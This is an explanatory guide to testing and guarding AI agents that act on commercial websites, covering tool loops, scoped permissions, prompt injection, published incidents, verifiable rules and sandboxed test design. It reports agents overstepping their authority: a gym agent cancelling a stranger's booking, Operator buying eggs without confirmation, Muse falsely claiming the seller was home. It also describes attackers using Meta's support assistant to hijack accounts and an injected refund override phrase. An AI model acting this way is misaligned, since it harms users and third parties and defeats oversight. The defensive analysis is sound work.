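# Testing and guardrails for AI agents that act on commercial websites

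## How an AI agent acts on a website

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or hands it to a person. On commercial websites, agents issue refunds, change bookings, negotiate sales and buy goods, either for the business that runs the site or for its customers. Their actions move money and change records, and agents in public use have already done harm. A business that plans to release an agent therefore has to test how it behaves and limit what it can do when it behaves badly.

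An agent can take actions on a website, such as issuing a refund, so a chatbot that only answers questions about the returns policy is not an agent. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word only for systems in which the model directs its own steps. It calls a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the steps in code. A tester can list every route through a workflow and try each one, but an agent's routes can't all be listed in advance. For example, an agent may look up an order before or after it answers, and may do so once or four times.

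### The agent loop

An agent has three basic components, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*: a model, tools and instructions. The instructions, or prompt, are text that the deployer writes for the model to read at the start of every conversation. The deployer is the business that puts the agent into service, often on a model that another company made. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as looking up an order or clicking a button. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how these parts fit together when the tools run on the deployer's own computers:

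1. The deployer's software sends the model the instructions, the customer's message and a description of each tool.
2. The model replies. If it needs a tool, the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request with the tool's name and the values to use (an order number, a sum of money).
3. The software reads the request and runs the tool.
4. The software sends the conversation back to the model with the result added.
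5. The model replies again, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

Deployers usually add other exits, such as a maximum number of turns.

The model, in Anthropic's words, "never runs anything on its own". It produces text in an agreed format, and a program determines what happens next. The model receives a tool's description and result, but not its code. Engineers call the software around the model the harness, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats it as a layer of both governance and engineering. Every action on the deployer's systems passes through the harness, where the deployer can inspect or refuse it. Some tools are exceptions. For example, Anthropic runs its web search tool on its own servers, and the deployer normally sees a call to it only after it has happened.

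### Example: a shop's refund agent

Suppose an online shop gives its agent three tools, for looking up orders, issuing refunds and messaging customers. The shop also requires staff approval for refunds above $50. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule as an example of the constraints that businesses place on agents. It points out that either an attacker or an honest mistake can cause the agent to break the rule, and that the shop loses the money either way.

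A customer writes that the coffee grinder in order 4417 arrived with a cracked jar and asks for a refund. The harness passes her message to the model, which calls the look-up tool with the number 4417. The shop's database shows one grinder, priced at $64 and delivered three days ago, with no earlier refund. The model then calls the refund tool for $64. Since that is above the limit, the harness does not run the tool but sends the proposed refund to a clerk, who checks the order and approves it. The harness then runs the tool and passes the result to the model, which calls the message tool to tell the customer that her money is on its way. The model's next reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

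The conversation above goes well, but in another run the model might make mistakes. It might look up the wrong order (4471), enter the wrong amount ($640), tell the customer that the refund has gone through before the clerk has approved it, or issue two $32 refunds, both under $50. A check on the amount would stop the $640 refund but not the premature message, which involves no payment. It would stop the two $32 refunds only if its programmer had anticipated them.

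### Company agents and browser agents

The refund agent is a company agent, which a business runs on its own site with tools connected to its own systems. A browser agent acts for a user on other companies' websites by reading pages, clicking and typing. The customer with the broken grinder could have given her complaint to a browser agent, which would have opened the shop's site, found her order, clicked through the returns form and typed in the reason.

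A browser agent uses the same loop with very different tools. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that captures the current tab as a screenshot, the page's underlying structure or both. The model then picks from a short list of actions such as click, scroll and navigate, and the agent performs the action and captures the tab again. The same action can have different effects. A click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. A refund tool, by contrast, only issues refunds, so a programmer can attach a rule about refunds to it.

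| | Company agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The business chooses them, each for a particular job | The agent's maker supplies general ones: click, type, open a page |
| Login | The business decides which of its systems each tool can reach | The agent works inside the user's own logged-in accounts |
| Rules | The business writes them, in the prompt and in the tools | The maker sets defaults, the user adjusts them, and each website enforces its own |
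| Outside text the model reads | Customers' messages, notes on orders | Every page the agent opens |

Because a browser agent works in sessions where the user has already signed in, it may be able to do anything the user could do there. Meng and colleagues add that nobody writes detailed rules for the agent beforehand, since the user states a task in everyday language. Makers partly make up for this with general precautions. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, starts in a mode that approves most actions automatically, according to *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. Even when a user has allowed every action on a site, the agent still asks for consent before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization, according to the *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. Google's Chrome agent requires confirmation before it makes purchases, sends messages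 or signs in through Google's password manager, SecurityWeek reported.

None of these precautions includes the shop's $50 rule, and the shop cannot add it to them. To apply the rule to customers' browser agents, the shop has to enforce it on its own server, as it already must for customers who use the site themselves.

### Where a control can sit

An agent's behaviour can be controlled through the model's training, the prompt, the tool, a separate check on the action, or a person who approves the action.

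The shop has little control over how the model is trained. The model's maker can train it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and stop when a task is unclear. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes training Claude on ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing. It reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, though the figure is the company's own and concerns its own products. Pausing is useful, but this training cannot encode a limit that one shop has chosen, such as $50.

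A shop can set a rule for the agent by adding a line to its prompt, and the rule is more or less in force within a minute. This control takes the least work to add and is the easiest to change.

The tool enforces the rule in code. Before paying a refund, the refund function returns an error if the amount is over 50 and no approval is on file. This is a scoped permission, a limit enforced outside the model on which tools, data, sites or amounts an agent may use. The shop can restrict the agent further by allowing refunds only to the card that paid for the order and by giving the agent no tool for changing prices.

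A guardrail is any check outside the model that can block, change or hold back what the agent does or says. The test inside the refund function is one. Other guardrails run separately from the tools and check messages and tool calls as they pass. A rule-based check is ordinary code and gives the same result every time for the same input. A model-based check uses a classifier or a second language model. It can assess things that code cannot, such as whether a message promises something the returns policy excludes, but it can also be wrong.

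OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that in its software kit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. Neither would cover a refund issued by an agent in the middle, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

When an action needs human approval, the agent pauses before taking it. In OpenAI's kit, the run records a pending request instead of executing the tool, and the application saves the state of the conversation. The run resumes from that point once someone has approved or rejected the action, which may be hours later. OpenAI's guide recommends this for cancelling orders, large refunds and payments, at least until the agent has proved reliable. Anthropic has observed that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval,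 and a clerk who must confirm every $6 refund will probably stop reading them. Requiring approval only for refunds above a set amount reduces the number of requests.

### A request in the prompt, a limit in the tool

The model reads the $50 rule as text, along with the customer's complaint and the order record. A clear rule makes a correct tool call more likely, but the prompt can't block the payment if the model calls the refund tool for $64 anyway. A rule in the tool's code can block it, because the code compares the amount with the limit regardless of what the model has written.

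Hong and colleagues tested AI agents on a benchmark of 50 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, with the airline's full policy in the prompt. They counted only breaches of rules that code could have enforced. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, broke at least one such rule in 52% of tasks. The newer GPT-5 did so in 20%, and in a further 10% the researchers could not determine the outcome. When they built the same rules into the tools, breaches necessarily fell to zero, because the code rejects every offending call. The gap between the two models suggests that better models break fewer rules, and the researchers expect further progress, but a lower average is little help to a shop that cannot afford a single unapproved $5,000 payout.

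Careless design can make a limit in the tool depend on the model again. If the refund function accepts a field called "approved" and the model fills it in, the shop is relying on the model to report approval correctly. The approval must reach the tool from the clerk's screen by a route the model cannot write to. The code also enforces only the rules the programmer wrote, so to catch two refunds of $32 that together exceed the limit, it must add up all refunds on an order instead of checking each call separately.

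The distinction matters most when somebody is trying to mislead the agent. Prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user or operator. For example, a customer can tell the agent to ignore all earlier instructions and refund $1,000. A browser agent may encounter such instructions in a product review or an email. The model receives the deployer's and the attacker's instructions as text in the same input, and it may follow the wrong ones. Anthropic trains its models to recognize these attacks and monitors for them, but states that even together these safeguards do not guarantee protection. The shop compares every refund with its limit, so it rejects the injected request for $1,000. A request for $45 would pass, so the limit caps the loss on each order but does not prevent the attack.

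### Finding a fault, catching it, ruling it out

Most deployers cannot access a model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal states, so they have to rely on black-box testing, which judges a system only by its inputs and outputs. An agent's outputs include tool calls as well as conversation. The harness can record every tool call with its values and result, so a tester can run the refund agent against a copy of the shop and check whether it issued any refund above $50 without a clerk's approval.

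Testing an agent on simulated customer complaints detects faults before release. If 4 of 200 simulated complaints end in an unapproved payout, the shop knows that the fault exists and roughly how common it is on similar complaints. The test does not prevent the fault from happening with the next real customer. Even if all 200 runs go well, the agent may still have a fault that appears only with a complaint nobody simulated.

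A check on the live agent can detect a fault as it happens, but it prevents the damage only if it finishes before the agent acts. OpenAI's guide says that guardrails run at the same time as the agent by default, so the customer doesn't have to wait for them. The agent may therefore send money before a guardrail flags the problem. A developer can instead make the agent wait for the result, which is usually better for refunds. A model-based check will still miss some bad tool calls.

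To make a fault impossible, the shop needs a limit that does not depend on anyone's judgment at the time, such as the sum check inside the refund tool. This limit requires no alarm and no estimate of how often the model errs, but it applies only to actions that go through it. If the shop later gives the agent a fourth tool, for issuing store credit, the agent could use it to give out $64 without going through the refund tool's check.

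## How deployed agents have failed

Agents in public use have agreed to sales, cancelled a stranger's gym booking and spent money without their users' approval. The press has covered five cases since early 2025. In four, the agent was acting for a customer, and in the fifth, Meta's support agent helped attackers take over Instagram accounts. The evidence is stronger for some cases than for others. Meta described the Instagram attacks in a breach notice, while most of what is known about the gym booking comes from one man.

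### Muse and the keyboard sale

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can act across a user's apps, in September 2026. Later that month Matt Robb, a Toronto YouTuber who reviews consumer technology, let it answer enquiries about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer the address of Robb's building and arranged a pickup for that evening, when Robb was out.

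The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages, according to the screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. At 9:27 Robb's account replied "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. These times come from a message Muse wrote to Robb, so they are a model's summary, not a log. They are consistent with the Guardian's finding, from its own review of the messages, that the buyer waited about 20 minutes. Muse apologized to the buyer in Robb's name before telling Robb what had happened, according to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

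Robb wrote that he had approved neither the price nor the pickup. David Singleton of the Muse team replied that whenever Meta had looked into similar reports, it had found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission (Constantin, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, 2026). Robb then reviewed the activity with Meta and found that Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and standing permission to send Marketplace messages, and that he had chosen "Allow Always". That permission covered a reply template containing the pickup address, which Robb had supplied. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit (EconoTimes, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, 2026). Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls".

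Both men can be right, because Robb gave Muse permission to send messages, and it can accept an offer, share an address or set an appointment by message. Meta describes separate checks for some other actions, such as sending email and making purchases, but Muse could commit Robb to a sale through the messages he had already allowed. Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. That would help future sellers choose, but one permission would still cover both answering a question and inviting a stranger to the seller's home unless Meta also splits it.

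The message "Yep I'm here!" was a separate fault, since no permission setting could make it true. Muse called it an auto-reply and suggested changing the automatic replies to stop them saying Robb was home without confirming it. A fixed template may have produced the sentence, in which case a better model would not have helped.

No money changed hands and the sale could be cancelled, but sharing the address with the buyer could not be undone. The buyer and Robb later cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer returned to buy something else. Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him, and Muse replied that it would comply. Like the $50 rule in the shop's prompt, this instruction is a request to the model and does not by itself narrow the standing permission.

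### The gym's waiting list

Andrew Bird, the head of AI at an Australian firm, used OpenClaw to try to book places in gym classes that fill up quickly. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a model use software and websites on its user's behalf. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Bird's copy ran on Anthropic's Claude. The AI Incident Database's entry *Andrew Bird* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6 and dates the incident to 30 April 2026.

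The agent found that it could book classes long before the gym opened them to members, because the system behind the gym's website did not enforce the booking window shown on the site. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether the agent could move him up. To find out, the agent tried to cancel the reservation of the person in first place, and succeeded. "The API has zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations", it told Bird, in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. (An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a system.) Bird, now third, told the agent to undo the change, but it had no way to restore the other member, who would have to rejoin the list.

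To answer Bird's question, the agent ran a test on the live system, which put a stranger's place at risk. Without touching anyone's booking, it could have reported that the system seemed to lack a check. The gym's software was also at fault because the server didn't check that the person cancelling a reservation was the person who had made it. That check would have blocked the request, whatever the agent was trying to do.

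No independent source has confirmed Bird's story. The press reports rely on his account and the messages he shared. The booking software's maker told Australia's ABC News that it did not discuss specific security matters, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*. Bird has since deleted the blog post in which he first described the incident and has not explained why, according to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, which relays the BBC. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, presents the case as an example of unintended agent behaviour but relies on ABC's report. The account is technically plausible and useful to deployers as a scenario, but it is weak evidence of how Claude or OpenClaw usually behaves.

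### Instagram's account recovery

In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that, among other things, helped people regain access to their accounts. Attackers soon used it to take over other people's accounts. *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the method shown in the attackers' videos. They used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the account's owner, then asked the assistant to link the account to an email address they controlled. A password reset link sent to that address let them set a new password and log in. The targets included the Obama White House account and accounts with short usernames, which fetch high prices on underground markets.

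Meta notified the attorney general of Maine that 20,225 accounts had been hijacked. The New York Times reported a total of about 34,000 affected accounts, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*. Roughly 20,000 of these were compromised in a way that exposed personal information. Thousands of other owners had their usernames changed or temporarily lost control of their profiles.

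Meta and outside analysts explain the attacks differently. Meta says the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the email address the requester gave matched the one on the account. The system then sent the reset link to the new address instead of refusing. The CyberSec Guru, a security site cited in The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, calls the case a "confused deputy" attack, in which an attacker tricks a program into using privileges the attacker lacks. On this reading, Meta gave the power to change email addresses and reset passwords to a model that cannot reliably tell honest requests from malicious ones.

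The two explanations differ on what was at fault, but in both, no check outside the model confirmed that the person asking owned the account, for instance by sending a confirmation to the address already on file. A stricter model would have had little evidence to distinguish owners from attackers, because an owner who had lost both a password and an old email account might type the same request.

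Sources also disagree on whether the attackers got past two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The Decoder reported that they bypassed it entirely, while Meta says they could log in only to accounts whose owners had not turned it on. Meta's version deserves more weight because the company has the login records and made its statement in a formal notice, although it also has an interest in making the incident look smaller.

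Unlike the gym agent, the assistant did only what it was asked, but the request came from attackers who had no right to make it. Meta's filing dates the incident to 17 April, and the company says it identified the flaw on 31 May, more than six weeks later. It then disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links and required extra authentication for accounts that might be affected. Returning an account to its owner does not undo an attacker's reading of private messages. Meta said it had no evidence showing what information, if any, the attackers had accessed.

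### Eggs from Operator, a stage from Tasklet

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent it has since replaced. OpenAI said Operator would ask for the user's approval before completing a purchase. The following month, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked it to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. Operator had access to his grocery delivery account and bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees, without asking him. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

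Fowler had asked the agent to search, so buying anything went beyond his request, and the price made it worse. The mistake was small and fairly easy to fix, since customers can often cancel a grocery order if they notice in time. Of the five cases, this one is the clearest evidence about safeguards, because the maker had promised a specific confirmation and the agent completed the purchase without it. In the keyboard sale, Robb expected the agent to ask him a second time, but the permission he had granted did not require it to.

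The Tasklet case involved far more money, and the public account of it is less detailed. Sebastian Heyneman, a San Francisco startup founder, told an agent from Tasklet, a company that automates routine business work, to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping*, citing the New York Times, reports that the agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he could not afford. The agent must have been able to deal with whoever was offering the slot. It went beyond the request either by exceeding Heyneman's budget or, if he had set none, by agreeing to a price.

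Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. That is possible, but CBS News does not quote Heyneman's prompt, and a prompt that set no budget would explain the result just as well. CBS News also does not report that he paid. If he did not, he may have been able to withdraw, depending on what the agent had agreed to in his name. Lee said that agents can already shop for people but that his company does not recommend using them for it.

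### Why these cases give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of tasks attempted, and press reports rarely include the second. If one of 100 pickups Muse arranged in September went wrong, its failure rate would be 1%. If one of 100,000 went wrong, the rate would be 0.001%. Newspapers would have printed the same story about Robb in either case. The Los Angeles Times, in *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), reported that downloads of Muse had risen steeply, but downloads don't measure how many sales it attempted.

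The Instagram figure, by contrast, is large because attackers who had found a working method kept using it. The total depends on how long the flaw stayed open and how many people knew of it, and it does not measure how often the assistant mishandled an honest customer. Nor can an incident count replace controlled tests, in which security researchers run a fixed set of attacks to estimate how often they succeed.

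The cases that reach the press are also unrepresentative. Robb reviews gadgets for an audience, Bird works in AI, Heyneman runs a startup and Fowler writes a technology column. A customer whose agent orders a jumper in the wrong size will probably send it back and tell nobody. Businesses see many of their own agents' errors but have little reason to publish them. Meta notified a state official because the attacks exposed personal data, but a shop that refunds $64 to the wrong customer will seldom have to report it. Deployers therefore can't treat a lack of bad press as a sign that an agent is safe.

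Early reports can also mislead about causes. Anyone who read about the keyboard sale in September would have concluded that Muse had ignored the limits on its authority, but by late October it was known that Robb had given it a standing permission. A developer working from the first account would have tried to make the model more obedient instead of examining the permission screen and the reply template. Muse apologised and took the blame for the false reply, but a model can write a convincing explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is correct. Only the record of messages, settings and tool calls can confirm it.

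A single well-documented case proves that a failure is possible. It also gives testers a scenario they can run many times on their own agent while counting the attempts.

### Sorting the failures by cause

Most of the five cases had more than one cause, and different people can remove different causes, so sorting the causes is more useful than sorting the incidents. For example, the gym agent's user could have given it read-only access, its developer could have made it ask before changing other people's records, and the booking company could have fixed its server.

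An agent misreads the scope of its authority when it takes a step that the user's request did not cover. The gym agent treated a question as permission to act. Operator was asked to find eggs and bought them. The keyboard sale belongs here only in part, because Robb's understanding of what "Allow Always" included differed from how the software applied it. To find this fault, a tester has to write down beforehand what the user has authorized and compare the agent's actions with that record.

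A missing check in the site or tool is an ordinary software fault that would exist without AI. A person with some technical skill could have sent the same cancellation request to the gym's server. Agents make such faults more dangerous because they may try requests that the website never offers its visitors, and because an assistant like Instagram's lets anyone reach a privileged function by typing a sentence. This type of fault is also the easiest to test for, because the tester can leave out the model and send the forbidden request straight to the tool.

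False statements can do harm even if every tool works correctly. One agent kept a buyer waiting outside a building by falsely telling them "Yep I'm here!", and Air Canada's chatbot, which only answered questions, misinformed a passenger about the airline's refund rules. A limit on payments would not have prevented either of these statements or the refund agent's premature message.

When an agent chooses the wrong product or amount, the user may well have authorized a purchase, but not that one. Heyneman wanted the slot but could not afford it. If Fowler had asked Operator to buy the cheapest eggs, Operator would have had the authority to buy them, but $31.43 could still have been the wrong amount. Code can compare a price with a budget if someone has set one. It is often harder to check whether a product is the right one, because users leave much of what they want unsaid.

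In the Instagram attacks, third parties manipulated the assistant by falsely claiming to own the account. The Decoder describes these attacks as prompt injection at their core, but the attackers didn't hide instructions in a web page or need to override the assistant's orders. A filter that looks for suspicious commands could easily miss a false claim of ownership, so testers need to try false claims as well as hidden instructions.

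A skipped confirmation occurs when an agent acts without the human approval its design requires, as Operator did. The remedy is to make the approval step impossible to bypass. If the design never required approval, the remedy is instead to decide which actions need it. Both failures first appear in a test as an action with no approval on record, so the tester has to check the written rules to tell them apart.

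| Cause | Where it appeared | Test that could reveal it | Control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread scope of authority | Gym booking, Operator, keyboard sale (disputed) | Ask the agent a question such as "Could I get a refund?" and check whether it changed any record | Read-only access until the user approves a change; separate permissions for replying, accepting an offer and sharing an address |
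| Missing check in the site or tool | Gym booking, Instagram | Send the forbidden request directly to the tool, without the model | A server check that the person asking owns the booking or account |
| False statement | Keyboard sale | Compare each factual claim in the agent's messages with the records at that moment | Holding back claims about payments, bookings or a person's whereabouts unless a record supports them |
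| Wrong product or sum | Operator, Tasklet | Set tasks with a known right item and a budget, then inspect the final order or agreement | A spending limit outside the model; the user's approval of the exact item and total |
| Manipulation by a third party | Instagram | Have testers pose as account owners and plant instructions in content the agent reads | Proof of identity through a contact already on file; no privileged tools for unverified users |
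| Skipped confirmation | Operator | Run purchases on a test site, withhold approval and see whether any order goes through | A payment tool that refuses to run without an approval the model cannot write |

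## Writing testable rules and building the tests

If the shop's policy says only that refunds should be "reasonable", two testers may disagree about whether the agent made a mistake by refunding $40 for a grinder bought seven months ago. The shop therefore has to write verifiable rules before it can build its tests. A rule is verifiable if a tester can tell from the record of the agent's actions whether the agent broke it, without interpreting vague words. An example is "No refund above $50 without a clerk's approval on file."

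### Rules in published benchmarks

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks published up to March 2026 and checked what rules each one gave the agent. They found no rules in 49 (61%). Another 19 (24%) stated only goals that depended on an undefined word, such as a ban on fulfilling "anything unsafe". Seven (9%) contained verifiable rules, and the remaining five gave too little information to classify.

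A benchmark without rules works only if the agent shares the benchmark designers' common sense. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent is supposed to refuse to help forge a passport, although its instructions contain no such rule. Few people would object, but an agent can't use common sense to work out how many days a shop allows for returns. Designers also don't always apply their own common sense consistently. In one task in CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for agents that manage customer records, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified. In another task, it is supposed to answer almost the same question. Hong and colleagues had planned to write rules for 20 benchmarks that lacked them, but dropped the plan because such conflicts were common.

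The review describes researchers' habits, which may differ from those of companies that write rules for their own agents. The shop can still take some encouragement from it, because the five benchmarks with verifiable rules that applied to everything the agent did all concern agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools, like the refund agent. A narrow job makes the rules easier to list, but somebody still has to list them, and 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents had no such rules.

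### Three rules for the refund agent

The shop can start by going through its existing policy sentence by sentence. Hong and colleagues did this with the airline policy in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found that only 51 of the policy's 120 sentences set a requirement the agent could meet or violate. The table shows rewrites of three sentences that might appear in a shop's policy.

| Vague rule | Verifiable rule | Where the tester looks |
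|---|---|---|
| Give refunds only when they are justified | Refund an order only within 30 days of delivery. Refunds on one order may not exceed the price paid, and a clerk must approve any refund that takes their total above $50 | Order, refund and approval records |
| Protect customers' privacy | Look up an order only if it belongs to the account the customer has signed in to | Every look-up call, with the account number of the session |
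| Don't mislead customers about refunds | Tell a customer that a refund has gone through only after the refund tool has reported success for that order | Times of messages and tool results |

To rewrite the refund rule, the shop had to choose a number of days, which the vague version didn't require. The new rule also covers less than the word "justified" did. The records can't show whether the jar was cracked, so if a customer lies about an undamaged grinder, the agent can refund her without breaking the rule. If the shop required a photo, a tester could check that one was on file, but not that it showed a crack.

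The privacy rule is the easiest to test, because a program can compare two account numbers for every look-up. The rule about messages needs some interpretation. A program can compare the times, but somebody has to decide whether "your money is on its way" means that the refund has gone through. The shop can remove that step by having the agent announce refunds only in a fixed sentence, which a program can recognize.

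Some rules lose too much of their meaning when they are rewritten to be testable. The airline policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and people can disagree about what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is more precise, but it would turn away a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble", which is asking in any ordinary sense. A business that finds this unacceptable can keep the vaguer rule, but must then pay people to judge the results or trust a model to do so. Rules about tone present the same choice.

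Two clear rules can also conflict. The shop may require a clerk's approval but also instruct the agent, in its prompt, to resolve every complaint in one conversation. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for browser agents in office software, handles conflicts by ranking the organization's policies first, the user's preferences second and the instructions for the current task last. In one example, the agent must keep a new code repository private even though the user has asked for a public one. If the shop doesn't rank its rules, a tester has no basis for grading a run in which the agent could follow only one of two conflicting rules.

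### Finding rules that nobody wrote

Rewriting a policy makes its rules testable, but it doesn't add rules that its writers forgot. Engineers look for those with hazard analysis, which starts from a harm and works back to the actions that could cause it. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst lists the losses the business wants to avoid, such as money paid to the wrong person, then asks how each action the system can perform could lead to one. The system might fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or carry on too long. The analyst writes a rule for each plausible case.

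For the refund tool, the analysis might produce these rules:

- **No action when one is due.** The agent apologizes and closes the conversation without paying a customer who qualifies. Rule: a conversation that contains a refund request must end in a refund, a stated reason for refusal or a handover to a clerk.
- **An action that should not happen.** A clerk has already refunded the order by phone. Rule: check refunds from every channel before paying.
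- **Wrong time.** The agent refunds a late parcel that arrives the next day. Rule: refund an undelivered order only after the carrier has confirmed the loss.
- **Carrying on too long.** The tool pays but returns no answer, and the agent calls it again. Rule: after a call without an answer, look up the order before trying again.

None of these cases involves a hostile customer or a refund above the limit, so a shop that tested only its $50 rule would miss all of them.

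Hong and colleagues used STPA to extend a set of rules for an assistant that works with medical records. A language model first wrote 50 rules from a description of the assistant's job and tools. An automated STPA tool, also running on a language model, then produced 5,138 candidates. To keep the work manageable, the researchers took a random 4% of these, merged similar ones, sampled again, split compound rules and removed duplicates, which left 38. No medical expert reviewed them, and some rules in the combined set were impossible with the tools the assistant had. A model can easily propose many rules, but random sampling can discard the most important one. A shop whose agent has three tools can do the analysis by hand, preferably with the clerks who handle its complaints.

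### Testing the agent and not only its model

The safety tests that the model's maker has already run may not predict how the shop's agent will behave, because those tests often put requests to the model in a chat. An older experiment shows why this matters. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) assembled BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents. They gave each request both to a model as a chat message and to a browser agent running on the same model. In one example, the chat request was for an email persuading someone to reveal a social security number, and the browser agent's task was to write that email to a particular address.

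OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The researchers added details such as the recipient's address to turn chat requests into browser tasks, and the new wording may explain part of the gap. Developers have also replaced the models in the study, so its percentages are out of date. Still, the same model behaved very differently once it had a browser and a task to carry out, so the shop has to test the agent it will release, with that agent's prompt, tools and harness.

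### A closed copy of the shop

The tester can't test the agent on real orders, so the shop builds a closed copy of its site. The copy has the same tools and database structure, invented customers, a payment service that moves no money and a mail server that delivers nothing. It must also have no connection to outside systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations run in misconfigured environments.

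To test a browser agent, testers have to copy other companies' websites. Kumar and colleagues built 40 synthetic sites for 77 of their 100 tasks and ran the sites on their own computers so that no agent could post to a real social network. Their copies had only the functions that each task needed, so an agent on the real site would face more buttons and more ways to go wrong.

Tests on live sites avoid that simplification but make failures harder to interpret. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that the agent may have lacked the ability, or the site may have blocked it or left out information it needed. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) accepted this difficulty in *RiskWebWorld* to measure agents under working conditions. They took 1,513 tasks from the risk checks of Ant International, a payments company. The tasks include verifying merchants and tracking shipments, on websites with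 pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out). The researchers left out tasks whose right answer would soon have changed, such as those that depended on flash sales. The best model succeeded in 49.1% of tasks. A maker of browser agents needs both kinds of test, starting with the closed copy, where a mistake does no harm.

Each test in the copy begins from a known state. For the grinder complaint, the database records that order 4417 cost $64, was delivered three days ago and has not been refunded. The tester restores this state before every run, because once the first run has refunded the grinder, the correct response in the second would be to refuse. The tester must also hold the date inside the copy constant, or the order will eventually pass the 30-day limit and the correct response will change from a refund to a refusal.

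*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business tasks built this way. Each task specifies the starting state, the customer's goal, the tools, a simulated customer, and automated checks to run at the end. The surrounding software resets the systems, keeps runs separate and logs what the agent does.

### The simulated customer

An agent that asks questions needs someone to answer them during testing. Employing people to play customers for hundreds of runs is slow, so testers usually use a second language model instead. For the grinder test, they might write a script in which the jar arrived cracked, the customer wants money rather than a replacement, and she gives the order number only if the agent asks for it. The simulated customer can't use the shop's tools, but in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench it has tools of its own, because a support agent has to talk a customer through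 changing phone settings.

The simulated customer can make mistakes too. If it gives order number 4471 instead of 4417, accepts a replacement or leaves before the clerk has replied, the grader may record a failure that the agent didn't cause. The simulated customer can also make the test too easy by volunteering details a real customer would leave out. A person needs to read the failed conversations, and a sample of the successful ones, before the shop changes its agent based on the score.

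Simulated customers may also resemble one another more than real customers do. To widen the range, τ-trait gives them different personas across 218 tasks in retail, airlines, telecom and telehealth, according to *CAST* (2026). *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives them emotions, in ten domains. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, criticizes earlier versions in other languages because machine translation made the conversations unnatural. To get scripts closer to what its own customers write, a shop can use complaints it has already received, with the names removed.

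### The grader

After each run, a grader checks whether the agent succeeded. The most dependable method is to compare the final database with its expected state. In the grinder test, order 4417 should have one refund of $64 and a clerk's approval, and no other record should have changed. The agent can reach this state in any way, so the tester doesn't have to predict the order of its steps or the wording of its messages.

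The final database does not show everything the agent did. If the agent opened a stranger's order and closed it again, or told the customer too early that her refund had gone through, the records would look the same as if it had not. The grader therefore needs the harness's record of tool calls and messages as well. It also has to check for unwanted side effects. *One Success Isn't Reliability* includes a course enrolment task in which the agent must leave the right enrolment in place without creating a duplicate or closing the support ticket early.

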